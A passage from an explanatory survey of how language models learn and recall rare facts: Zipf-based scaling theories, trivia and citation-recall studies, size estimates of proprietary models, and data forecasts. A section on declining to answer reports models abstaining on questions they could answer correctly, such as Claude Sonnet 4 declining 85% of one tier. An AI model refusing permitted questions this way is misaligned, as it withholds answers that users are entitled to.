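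The result was different when the task was to predict the last token from the ones before it. A transformer's loss fell with the same exponent whether the rules were equally common, Zipf-distributed, or so unequal that each symbol used just one rule. The rule distribution changed only the local shape of the curve and the final loss.

To learn more of the tree, the network must detect how words further back correlate with the next token, and these correlations weaken with distance. In the experiment, which used 32 symbols with 8 rules each, every extra level of the tree takes about 64 times as much data to learn and cuts the loss above the floor to about a quarter. Since 4 is the cube root of 64, this excess loss falls as D^(−1/3), where D is the amount of data, whatever the value of s.

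Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, applied the same idea to real text. Suppose that the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^−ρ. Random variation in an estimate from D tokens is about 1/√D, so a model can use context only up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2ρ)). If the loss above the floor falls as n^−γ when the usable context grows, it falls with data as

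D^(−γ/(2ρ))

They measured γ = 0.325 and ρ = 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of machine-written short stories, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, γ = 0.265 and ρ = 0.94 give 0.141. Both exponents agreed with the slopes of the loss curves of transformers trained on growing amounts of that text. The predictions do not come purely from the text, because counting every long context is infeasible and they had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models, though different architectures gave consistent values. The tests covered useful contexts of a few tens of tokens, and it is unknown whether the same mechanism governs models trained on trillions of tokens.

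This does not refute the Zipf account for facts. When Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart used a tree with only one level, the network only had to learn which symbols go together, and its loss followed the exponent (s−1)/s. Learning Dante's birthplace resembles that case, because the model must memorise it and Dante's name is often only a few words away. But most tokens are not facts, so the slope of the average loss may reflect longer contexts even if recall of facts follows Zipf's law.

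### Skills that wait their turn

Skills also compete for the same training steps. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, a network learned two parity tasks, one present in every example and the other in a tenth of them. Based on frequency alone, the rare task should have taken ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long, because progress on it was slow until the network had learned the common task and then sped up. *Physics of Skill Learning* calls this the Domino effect.

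Its explanation treats the network's parameters as a resource that skills share. If u_i is the part of skill i that the network has not learned yet, then

du_i/dt = −η · p_i·u_i / (Σ p_j·u_j + N₀)

The most common skill has the largest p_i·u_i at first, so it gets most of the resource. As its u_i shrinks, its share falls and the next skill's share grows. N₀ is the part of the resource that is wasted, for example through noise in small batches. The Domino model is the limiting case in which skills are learned strictly one after another.

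If nothing were wasted, the rates of all skills would add up to η at every moment, so a network would master skills at a steady pace however rare they are. Under Zipf's law, the loss would then fall with training steps as a power law with exponent s−1 instead of (s−1)/s. For the parity puzzles with s = 1.4, the exponent would be 0.40 instead of 0.29, which is closer to the 0.45 that Michaud and colleagues measured.

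The speed-up should fade for rare skills. In the solution to the equation, waste adds a delay proportional to N₀/p_i, which grows faster with rank than the rest of the learning time. Once this delay dominates, the slope returns to (s−1)/s. Clean dominoes also require steep frequencies and a suitable optimiser. In simulations, they appeared reliably with sign descent but not with gradient descent or Adam, and only for the first few skills when s was large. No optimiser can make up for missing exposures, so the effect probably matters more for common skills than for facts that appear only a few times in a run.

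### From Zipf's law to a limit on learning

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, approaches the problem as one of information theory, without assuming anything about how networks train. The argument has three links:

1. Zipf's law with exponent s implies Heaps's law with β = 1/s.
2. If each item carries some information that nothing else in the text reveals, the total information in the text is a part proportional to D plus a part that grows at least as fast as D^β. The linguistic conjecture that text behaves this way is called Hilberg's hypothesis.
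3. The extra information per new token then shrinks no faster than D^−(1−β), and a model that has read D tokens cannot anticipate it.

The exponent from Hutter's theory is an upper limit on how fast a learner's loss can fall, since 1 − β equals (s−1)/s.

The proof of the second link uses a simple artificial text in which every token names a numbered fact and gives its value, true or false. The values never change, and knowing one fact's value doesn't help predict another's. Hutter's learner learns from essentially this kind of text. Dębowski presents the text as an abstraction of language, not a description of it.

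For real text, estimates based on data compression put β at about 0.8, which corresponds to s = 1.25. The limits are then 0.2 for the data exponent and 0.25 for the size exponent. The quantization model predicts that the exponents equal these limits, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 and 0.076, which are well within them. Their size exponent is also smaller than their data exponent, which the quantization model rules out because s−1 always exceeds (s−1)/s. Dębowski reports that later experiments found the size exponent to be larger, as expected, and suggests that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of how much a model stores.

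Dębowski also suggests that the numbered facts could instead be the arbitrary shapes of words, since a rare word's meaning doesn't determine its spelling. A model learning only the spelling of rare words could then produce the same loss curve as one learning rare facts.

### When stages become visible

An aggregate curve shows stages when the model learns many of the things it averages over at about the same point. In Lu and Zhang's web-text experiments, recall rose from 20% to 80% over roughly a tenfold range of exposures. Recall on a test of equally common facts would therefore rise over about a tenfold increase in data. If the facts differed in frequency by a factor of 1,000, the rise would take about a 10,000-fold increase and look gradual. Because learning at each frequency is spread over about a tenfold range, a gap in the frequency distribution must be considerably wider than tenfold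 to leave a visible stall.

Jumps are therefore most likely to appear on narrow tests. Michaud and colleagues use this to explain why some benchmark scores improve suddenly with model size while others improve steadily. In their account, the sudden ones depend on one quantum, or on several of similar rank. The scoring method can also make a jump sharper. If a question requires five independent facts, a model that recalls each with 50% probability answers correctly 3% of the time, while one that recalls each with 90% probability answers correctly 59% of the time.

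The group must also be large enough to noticeably change the average loss. Suppose that answers about court records make up one token in 100,000 and that a model learns them all at once, lowering its loss on each by 5. The average loss falls by 0.00005, too little to notice. Minniti and colleagues cite research that found such breakthroughs in language models by measuring the loss separately for different groups of examples. A bend in a curve over training steps can also come from a change in the learning rate rather than from what the model is learning.

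### What a smooth curve leaves open

Many processes smooth out the steps, so it is hard to tell from the smooth curve which of them produced it. The table illustrates this by converting each published slope into the Zipf exponent s it would imply if fact frequencies were the only cause.

| Measurement | Implied s |
|---|---|
| Loss against model size, Pythia (Michaud and colleagues) | 1.08 |
| Loss against data, Wikipedia articles (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues) | 1.16 |
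| Loss against data, TinyStories (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues) | 1.23 |
| Compression of large text collections (Dębowski) | 1.25 |
| Loss against model size, Chinchilla study | 1.34 |

The TinyStories value equals the s that Smith and colleagues obtained for concepts in the scholarly literature. But short stories contain hardly any scholarly concepts, and the growth in usable context explains the slope without any reference to facts. A researcher who had only the two numbers might mistake the match for confirmation.

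Other theories explain power-law loss differently. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) derives it from a power law in the data's spectrum, meaning how much of the data's variation lies in each independent direction. In that model, loss levels off where the spectrum ends, much as it would once every fact in a finite list had been learned. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues also cite models that produce power-law loss from data with no explicit power law.

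A more decisive test is to change only the frequencies of facts. When Pan and colleagues did this with invented biographies, more unequal frequencies made the loss fall faster with model size, as the Zipf account predicts. When Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart changed the frequencies of rules in their next-token experiments on artificial languages, the slope did not change. The two results are compatible if the biographies mostly test memory and the artificial languages mostly test the use of context. Predicting natural text requires both, and the average loss does not separate their effects.

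## Measured recall of rare facts in trained models

The most direct way to study recall of rare facts is to question trained models about them, as researchers have done with trivia, scholarly references and obscure details from databases. In these tests, recall improves with both model size and fact frequency. It is less clear how far this trend extends, and whether a model that gives a wrong answer never stored the fact or stored it but could not retrieve it.

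### Trivia questions and document counts

In a study that first appeared in 2022, Kandpal and colleagues tested two families of open models, BLOOM (560 million to 176 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion). They gave each model four example questions with answers, then a test question, and marked a response correct only if it exactly matched a listed answer. For every question, they had counted the training documents that name both its subject and its answer.

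BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around ten relevant pretraining documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Model size mattered even for very common facts. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as BLOOM-560M.

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are harder by looking at how people did on Natural Questions, a set of questions that users typed into Google. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. GPT-Neo models followed the same pattern when they received the right paragraph. The closed-book models therefore did worse on questions about rare facts because they lacked the facts, not because the questions were harder to understand.

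When Kandpal and colleagues retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model without the matched documents, its recall fell mainly on common facts. The original model already did poorly on questions with few documents, so deleting those documents made little difference. The experiment is good evidence that documents cause recall of common facts, but it provides little evidence about what a handful of documents contributes. The retrained model also had 30% fewer training steps, which may explain a small part of its drop in recall.

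### The extrapolation to a quadrillion parameters

For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98). Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend to estimate how large a model would need to be to do well. Their introduction gives one quadrillion parameters (10^15) as an example, but their detailed analysis estimates that matching people, or a strong system trained for the task, would take over a quintillion (10^18). The BLOOM models span a factor of about 300 in size, and even the smaller estimate is about 5,700 times the size of the largest one.

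Later models have done far better than this implied. DeepSeek's largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 1/600 of a quadrillion, and published estimates for the leading proprietary models are also in the trillions. Yet Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of the 1,000 difficult factual questions in SimpleQA Verified from its parameters alone, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AA-Omniscience, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall in economically important fields, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. The best score on an earlier version of the leaderboard was 57%, for GPT-5.5. Neither test uses Kandpal's rare questions, so the scores can't be used to revise the quadrillion-parameter estimate, but they show that much smaller models can recall a large share of obscure facts.

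The target was also unusually demanding, because it was the accuracy of people who were reading the answer in a Wikipedia article. The BLOOM models all used the same training collection, so the line describes the effect of increasing size while the text stays the same. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, a model ten times larger had a frequency cutoff about 14 times lower. At that rate, a 55-fold increase in size would move the cutoff from 100 documents to one. BLOOM's accuracy rose much more slowly than this would predict, which suggests that it was limited not only by size but also by other factors, such as too few exposures.

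Training methods can also shift the line. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct short answers to factual questions, and removed any test question that asked for a fact used in the reward training. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions for the Qwen2.5 family.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
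| 7 billion parameters | 21.4% | 34.1% |
| 14 billion | 25.2% | 41.9% |
| 32 billion | 27.9% | 42.1% |
| 72 billion | 34.6% | 49.6% |

The smallest model gained about as much from this training as it would have from growing tenfold. These figures are not comparable with BLOOM's because they cover common as well as rare questions, and another language model graded the answers more leniently than exact matching would. But an extrapolation based only on model size, with the training method fixed, does not account for gains of this kind.

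### Scholarly references and an S-curve

Smith and colleagues fitted one formula to both size and frequency. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, which has about 1.2 million works in OpenAlex, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The models produced 8,913 references. The program SourceVerify compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with online indexes, and a language model judged whether the reference was relevant. Each reference's quality is the product of the two scores and lies between 0 and 1.

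Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other researchers on the study checked it against human ratings. It agreed with the ratings 94.4% of the time and never accepted a fabricated reference.

For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ N + 0.46 · log₁₀ W − 5.19)

where N is the number of parameters in billions, W is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula explains 60% of the variance in quality, and size alone explains 42%. Some of the rest comes from differences in training, since models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23.

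According to the formula, a tenfold increase in parameters improves recall as much as an increase of about 1,600-fold in a topic's number of works. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches a quality of 0.5 on topics with about 70,000 works, and a model with 400 billion parameters reaches it on topics with about 800 works.

At the bottom of the curve, models produce references by filling in a template. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, of which SourceVerify could confirm 22. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Near the top of the curve, scores level off on common topics but lag on rare ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters, although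 their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures extrapolate from a curve fitted to models of up to 405 billion parameters, so they have the same weakness as the quadrillion figure.

Topic size is an imperfect proxy for fact frequency, because a larger topic has more facts in it as well as more text about each. A model asked about climate change can choose ten famous papers from more than a million, while a model asked about rural school dropout must name almost a third of the papers OpenAlex lists on the topic. Quality could therefore rise with topic size even if a typical paper on a large topic were no better known than one on a small topic. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their measure combines the two effects.

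Counting each paper's citations avoids this problem. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer science topics, checked all 100 by hand, and found that 17 did not exist. For the rest, the similarity between the model's reference and the true one rose linearly with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (r = 0.75), and references to papers with more than about 1,200 citations were nearly verbatim. GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than venues and page numbers, so facts about the same paper are not equally easy to learn. But the sample is small, comes from one model, and leaves out papers too obscure for that model to name.

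Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern across ten models. The median citation count of correctly recalled papers fell by slightly more than half for every tenfold increase in model size. It was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

### Obscure facts in 93 open models

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put the same questions to a much wider range of models. The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of increasing rarity, and excludes questions whose answers a model could compute. In the harder tiers, a model must identify, for example, when a particular museum opened, or a little-known computer scientist's research area and one related paper or system. A model's score is its average accuracy across the seven tiers.

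Across 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, accuracy on the questions left after Li removed 89 ambiguous ones rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameter count (R² = 0.91). The models ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number active at a time, as expected if the idle parameters also store facts.

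The results also show that models' recall of an entity's name rises more with its prominence than their recall of its founding or opening year. A famous bridge, for example, appears in thousands of documents, but few of them say when it opened. Li measured prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the entity. For entities with one to five editions, models got 30% of names and 26% of years right. For those with 16 or more, they got 73% of names but only 47% of years.

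Newer open models did no better than older ones of the same size. In a regression on 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, each later month added 0.13 percentage points of accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The "densing law", which holds that the number of parameters needed for a given general capability halves about every 3.5 months, predicts 1.29 points. The top of the interval is equivalent to multiplying a model's parameter count by about 1.8 each year, compared with about 11 under the densing law. The data therefore allow for slow progress in storing facts but rule out progress at the pace seen on reasoning tests.

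### Estimating the size of proprietary models

Because accuracy tracks size closely, Li used the line in reverse to estimate the sizes of models whose developers do not disclose them. Each estimate has a 90% range from about one-third to three times the estimated size. The most recent results include models from mid-2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
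| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Elon Musk publicly put Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters, which is within the estimated range.

The threefold range covers only the scatter of open models around the line. It leaves out the larger effect of how Li scored the answers. The first version of the study deducted points for wrong answers and estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the study's description. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess wrongly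 more often. They also found that 131 questions, about 9%, were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters.

Li replied that it would not be honest to give a single estimate, and listed estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule. The revised version deducts nothing for wrong answers, which gives the 4.7 trillion in the table. Only two of the open models used to fit the line have a trillion parameters or more, so the ranking of models and the order of magnitude are more useful than the individual numbers. The finding that newer models do no better at a given size held in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC tried.

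### Why accuracy rises in a straight line

A straight line against log size seems to fit Zipf's law naturally. The usual explanation, which Li also gives, is that the number of facts above a model's frequency cutoff grows logarithmically as the cutoff falls. But that is not what a power law implies. Under Zipf's law with exponent s, the number of facts with a frequency above f is

(C/f)^(1/s)

which is a power of the cutoff. If model size sets the cutoff, the number of stored facts is simply proportional to N. Smith and colleagues also derive a power law for the share of facts recalled, then put its logarithm through an S-curve that they chose for convenience.

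The straight line comes from how researchers choose the questions. Suppose there are 10 billion facts with s = 1.23, and a model stores one fact for every 100 parameters, starting with the most common. The table shows this model's accuracy on three tests of the same knowledge.

| Parameters | Facts stored | Questions drawn evenly from all facts | Questions drawn as often as text mentions the fact | Questions spread evenly over orders of magnitude of rank |
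|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 million | 0.01% | 96.8% | 60% |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 0.1% | 98.3% | 70% |
| 10 billion | 100 million | 1% | 99.2% | 80% |
| 100 billion | 1 billion | 10% | 99.7% | 90% |
| 1 trillion | 10 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the last column, a tenth of the questions are about the ten most common facts, a tenth about the next 90, a tenth about the next 900, and so on. Each tenfold increase in model size lets the model store one more group, which adds ten points. In general, if the list has M facts and the model stores K of them, accuracy is log K / log M. Since K is proportional to N, accuracy rises linearly with log N. If the amount of training data D set the cutoff instead, K would be proportional to D^(1/s), so accuracy would also rise linearly with log D.

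Li's test is built in nearly this way. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's "landmark" model answers it correctly and the next smaller landmark does not. The first five landmarks have 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and about 1,000 billion parameters, so the tiers are spaced fairly evenly in log size. If every model did as well as the landmark of its size, one with 0.5 billion parameters would pass one tier of seven, or 14%, and one with a trillion would pass five, or 71%. That is a gain of 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, close to the 16 that Li measured.

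The slope therefore mostly reflects the choice of landmarks. The other models fall near the line, though, which the design does not guarantee. This shows that questions hard for one developer's models tend to be hard for similar-sized models from others, as we would expect if the same facts are rare in all developers' training text.

Within a single tier, accuracy instead follows an S-curve. A tenfold increase in model size raises accuracy by 30 points in the fourth tier, but by only 7 in the first, which nearly every model passes, and 2 in the seventh, which nearly every model fails. The straight line is the average of these staggered curves.

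In the table, every ten-point gain is a tenfold increase in stored facts, so a straight line on such a test does not mean diminishing returns in the number of facts a model stores. The line also has no meaning beyond the range of rarity that the questions cover. Li's line would reach 100% at about 58 trillion parameters, but a model of that size would still have rarer facts left to learn.

### When a model declines to answer

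All of these tests count a declined question as a fact the model doesn't know, although some models decline questions they might get right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's test, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In the fifth tier, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. Declined questions probably also explain the low estimate for Claude Opus 4.8, which Li treats as a lower limit.

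In Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* results, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time when given only the question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the time, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026, Epoch AI began adding an instruction not to abstain and stopped using the scores it had measured without one. The instruction makes models easier to compare, but it also means that lucky guesses count as recall.

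Declining to answer also makes it harder to measure how fact frequency affects recall. A well-calibrated model declines mostly when it is unsure, and it is least sure about rare facts, so its recall appears to fall more steeply with rarity than that of a model that always guesses.

### Facts that are stored but not retrieved

A model can also answer wrongly when its parameters contain the right answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts a model hadn't stored from facts it had stored but couldn't recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving the model the article text up to the answer and asking it to continue the text or answer a question. They tested recall by asking four questions without the article, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. To pass the recall test, a model had to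 get all four right in most of its attempts.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. In smaller models, storage was the main problem. The share of facts that Gemma 3 had not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version.

Frequency affected recall more than it affected storage. Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. When the model could reason before answering, recall rose by 20 points for the rare facts and by 11 for the popular ones.

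A fact can count as "stored" here even if the model can only complete a familiar passage containing it and cannot otherwise use it, as with Allen-Zhu and Li's models with one biography per person. Calderon and colleagues also warn that the findings may not carry over to sources other than Wikipedia. Even Wikipedia's least-viewed pages are probably much better represented in training text than a court record or a botanist's field notes.

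Reasoning does help models recall facts they otherwise miss, though. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 100 answers per question from models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Reasoning increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer, and the advantage often grew with the number of samples. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled that share. About 90% of those questions need only one fact, so the gain did not come mainly from combining facts.

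Part of the gain came from the extra computation alone. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Most of the remaining gain came from related facts that the model wrote down while reasoning, since giving it a short list of those facts with reasoning off recovered most of the improvement. But when the model invented a related fact, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

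Models do not recall as much by default as they can. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its recall by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions, but did not help on mathematics.

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning without any written reasoning. Before training, they drew 128 answers from each model for every question. Among questions where the model's default answer was wrong, training corrected about 52% of those where the correct answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in the 128 samples, and 6% to 13% of those where it had never appeared. With 256 samples, the original models could usually produce the answers that training had made their default. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training mostly turns facts the model already has into its default answers.

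However, repeated sampling can exaggerate how much a model has stored. A model that knows nothing about a person's home town and guesses evenly among 100 cities has a 92% chance of naming the right one at least once in 256 attempts. This objection applies less to gains in the accuracy of the model's first answer, because the test facts were not in the reward training and random guessing would not give the trained model an advantage.

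In these results, the exposure threshold τ depends on the test. A model needs the fewest exposures to continue a familiar passage, more to answer a question after reasoning, and the most to answer directly however the question is worded. A measured frequency cutoff therefore applies only to the kind of test used to measure it.

Better retrieval seems to stop helping with the rarest facts, at least in models too small to have stored them. Reinforcement learning did not reliably improve the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on the original SimpleQA, where they answered only 4% to 5% of questions correctly both before and after training. Such training needs at least an occasional correct answer to reward. Li compared 30 models with and without reasoning and found an average gain of 2.3 points from reasoning, with the largest gains in the third and fourth tiers and none in the seventh.

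## Forecasting what more data will buy

Better retrieval cannot recover a fact that a model never stored, so for the rarest facts developers have to change the training, most obviously by adding text. With the formulas for a learner with an exposure threshold, they can forecast the effect of a planned increase in data. The forecast depends on the Zipf exponent s and on several assumptions that real training often breaks.

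### A worked forecast

For a model with exposure threshold τ, the number of known facts is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/s), and the frequency-weighted gap, the share of fact mentions it can't recall, to (D/τ)^(−(s−1)/s). If D grows tenfold and τ stays the same, then

facts known grow by a factor of 10^(1/s)

the gap shrinks to 10^(1/s)/10 of its former size

Michaud and colleagues' grouping of tokens and Smith and colleagues' maximum-likelihood fit both gave s = 1.24. The table shows the forecast for that value, a lower one and a higher one. The last column is for a test whose questions are spread evenly over the orders of magnitude of rank in a list of 10 billion facts.

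| s | Facts known after a tenfold increase in data | Share of the frequency-weighted gap removed | Points gained on the evenly spread test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.1 times as many | 19% | 9 |
| 1.24 | 6.4 times as many | 36% | 8 |
| 2 | 3.2 times as many | 68% | 5 |

At s = 1.24, a model can learn 6.4 times as many facts and still fail on 64% of the mentions it failed on before, because the new facts are rare. The share of mentions it fails on is proportional to the number of known facts multiplied by the frequency of the rarest known fact. The number rises 6.4-fold and the frequency falls tenfold, so the share falls to 0.64 of its previous value.

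For example, a model that knows the 100 million most common facts in an infinite list with Zipf exponent s = 1.24 misses 1.05% of fact mentions. With ten times the data, it knows 640 million facts and misses 0.67%, so its score on a test drawn from ordinary text rises from 98.9% to 99.3%. Its score on a test drawn evenly from the 10 billion most common facts rises from 1% to 6.4%.

The right forecast for a benchmark therefore depends on how its makers chose the questions. Performance on questions sampled evenly from a database tracks the number of known facts, while the loss on facts in ordinary text tracks the gap. Performance on questions that people type into a search engine probably tracks the gap more closely than the number of known facts, because users mostly ask about well-known things.

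SimpleQA Verified tracks neither. According to Epoch AI, human workers wrote the original questions, which were selected for being difficult for GPT-4, and some were later filtered against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many of its facts should therefore lie near or below those models' frequency cutoffs. A newer model's score rises quickly while its cutoff moves through that range and slowly afterwards. FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), starts from questions that reflect many users' interests but keeps only those that are hard for models, so its scores don't estimate frequency-weighted recall either.

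### How the forecast can fail

The forecast uses a single exponent, but Smith and colleagues found values of 3 to 4 among niche topics. Once a model's cutoff reaches a tail with s = 3, ten times the data yields only 2.2 times as many facts but removes 78% of the gap in frequency-weighted recall. A forecast with s = 1.24 would overstate the number of newly learned facts more than fourfold and understate the improvement in frequency-weighted recall by more than half. Novikov notes that researchers have found such "broken" power laws in machine learning, where the exponent changes past a characteristic scale.

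The result also changes if the list of facts is finite. If the list in the example ends at 10 billion facts, the model misses 0.71% of mentions at first and 0.33% after the tenfold increase. The increase therefore removes 54% of the gap instead of 36%, although the number of known facts grows as before.

The forecast also assumes that the model can store the new facts. If it can store only twice as many as it does now, ten times the data doubles the number stored and removes 15% of the gap, and any further text adds nothing. Li cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. Kandpal and colleagues' quadrillion-parameter estimate instead assumes a larger model trained on the same text.

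Another assumption is that new text comes from the same distribution as the old, but developers remove part of what they collect. *DeepSeek-V4* describes filtering automatically generated and templated pages out of the web text for the V4 models to reduce the risk of model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when models train on other models' output. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which covers a later model, also describes removing the output of weaker models and poor machine translations. Its developers call such text "implicit duplication" because it mostly restates existing information, and they think it may be harmful in long training runs.

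Such filters can help or hurt rare facts. Removing redundant rewrites of a famous biography raises the share of everything else in the training data. But if templated pages are the only ones that give the opening years of small-town bridges, removing those pages makes the facts rarer or eliminates them.

A second pass over the corpus teaches nothing to Hutter's learner, which has learned every fact in it after the first. For a learner that needs 100 exposures, a second pass brings every fact with 50 to 99 mentions up to the threshold, so it works about as well as doubling the corpus with new text. Exact repetition probably helps real models less, since they benefit from varied wording. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* mentions epoch counts (the number of passes over each part of the data), so its total of 45 trillion tokens probably includes some repeats.

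A learning curve fitted just before a gap in the frequency distribution doesn't predict the stall that the gap causes. In the three-tier world, the unseen mass halves from 0.422 to 0.211 as D grows from 100,000 to a million mentions. Extending that trend predicts 0.106 at 10 million mentions, but the true value is 0.164. At 100 million mentions, the trend predicts 0.053 and the true value is 0.027, so the forecast is first too optimistic and then too pessimistic. Novikov lists several methods for predicting where a learning curve will level off from its first part, including mixtures of standard curve shapes and Bayesian neural networks. None of them can detect a gap in frequencies that the training data has not yet reached, but counting facts by frequency in a larger sample of text could reveal it.

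### What successive models show

Newer models can recall more rare facts. For about three years, Li has asked new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest run by a student group at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenge titles from the 2023 contest. By April 2026, models from three companies could list challenges from several years in a row. But the models came from different developers, and more pages about the contest may have appeared online, so this example cannot show whether more data, larger models or better training was responsible.

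DeepSeek's models allow a better comparison because the company publishes their sizes and amounts of training text. DeepSeek tested all of them as base models, before post-training and without search. Each prompt included 25 example questions for SimpleQA Verified and five for MMLU-Pro.

| Base model | Parameters | Pretraining text | SimpleQA Verified | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 32 trillion tokens | 30.1% | 68.3% |
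| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a lookup memory | 45 trillion tokens, including images | 42.3% | 74.1% |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion tokens | 55.2% | 73.5% |

V4-Flash and V4-Pro trained on nearly the same amount of text, so the 25-point difference between them on SimpleQA Verified comes almost entirely from size. This difference is equivalent to 33 points for a tenfold increase in parameters, close to the 30 that Li measured on questions of medium rarity. On TriviaQA, which has many more questions about common facts, V4-Pro scored only 2.8 points higher than V4-Flash (85.6% versus 82.8%).

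V4.1-Flash had 41% more training text than V4-Flash. At s = 1.24, that would give about 1.3 times as many known facts if data were the limit, or about four points on the scale set by V4-Flash and V4-Pro. But V4.1-Flash is also larger. Based on size alone, a line between V4-Flash and V4-Pro predicts a score of 39.8% if only the 552 billion main parameters count, and 44.2% if the lookup memory counts too. The actual score lies between these predictions, so we can't tell from these results whether the extra data added four points.

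DeepSeek describes V4.1-Flash as comparable to V4-Pro in world knowledge. The two models are comparable on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, but V4.1-Flash scores 13 points lower on SimpleQA Verified. A developer who judged the model on academic tests alone would miss its weaker recall of rare facts.

Training methods and text quality matter too. V3.2, an earlier DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, scored 28.3% on SimpleQA Verified. V4-Flash scored slightly higher with fewer than half as many parameters, although the size trend would put it about 12 points below V3.2. DeepSeek credits architecture, data quality and optimisation. Together they added about 14 points, as much as making the model 2.7 times larger. A gain of this size is within the scatter that Li found between models of the same size, so it is compatible with the finding that newer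 open models do not, on average, store many more facts per parameter.

The score can still change considerably after pretraining without any new text. The finished V4-Pro scored 45.0% without reasoning and 57.9% at its highest reasoning effort, while V4-Flash scored 23.1% and 34.1%. Reasoning added 11 to 13 points, about half the gap between the larger and smaller models.

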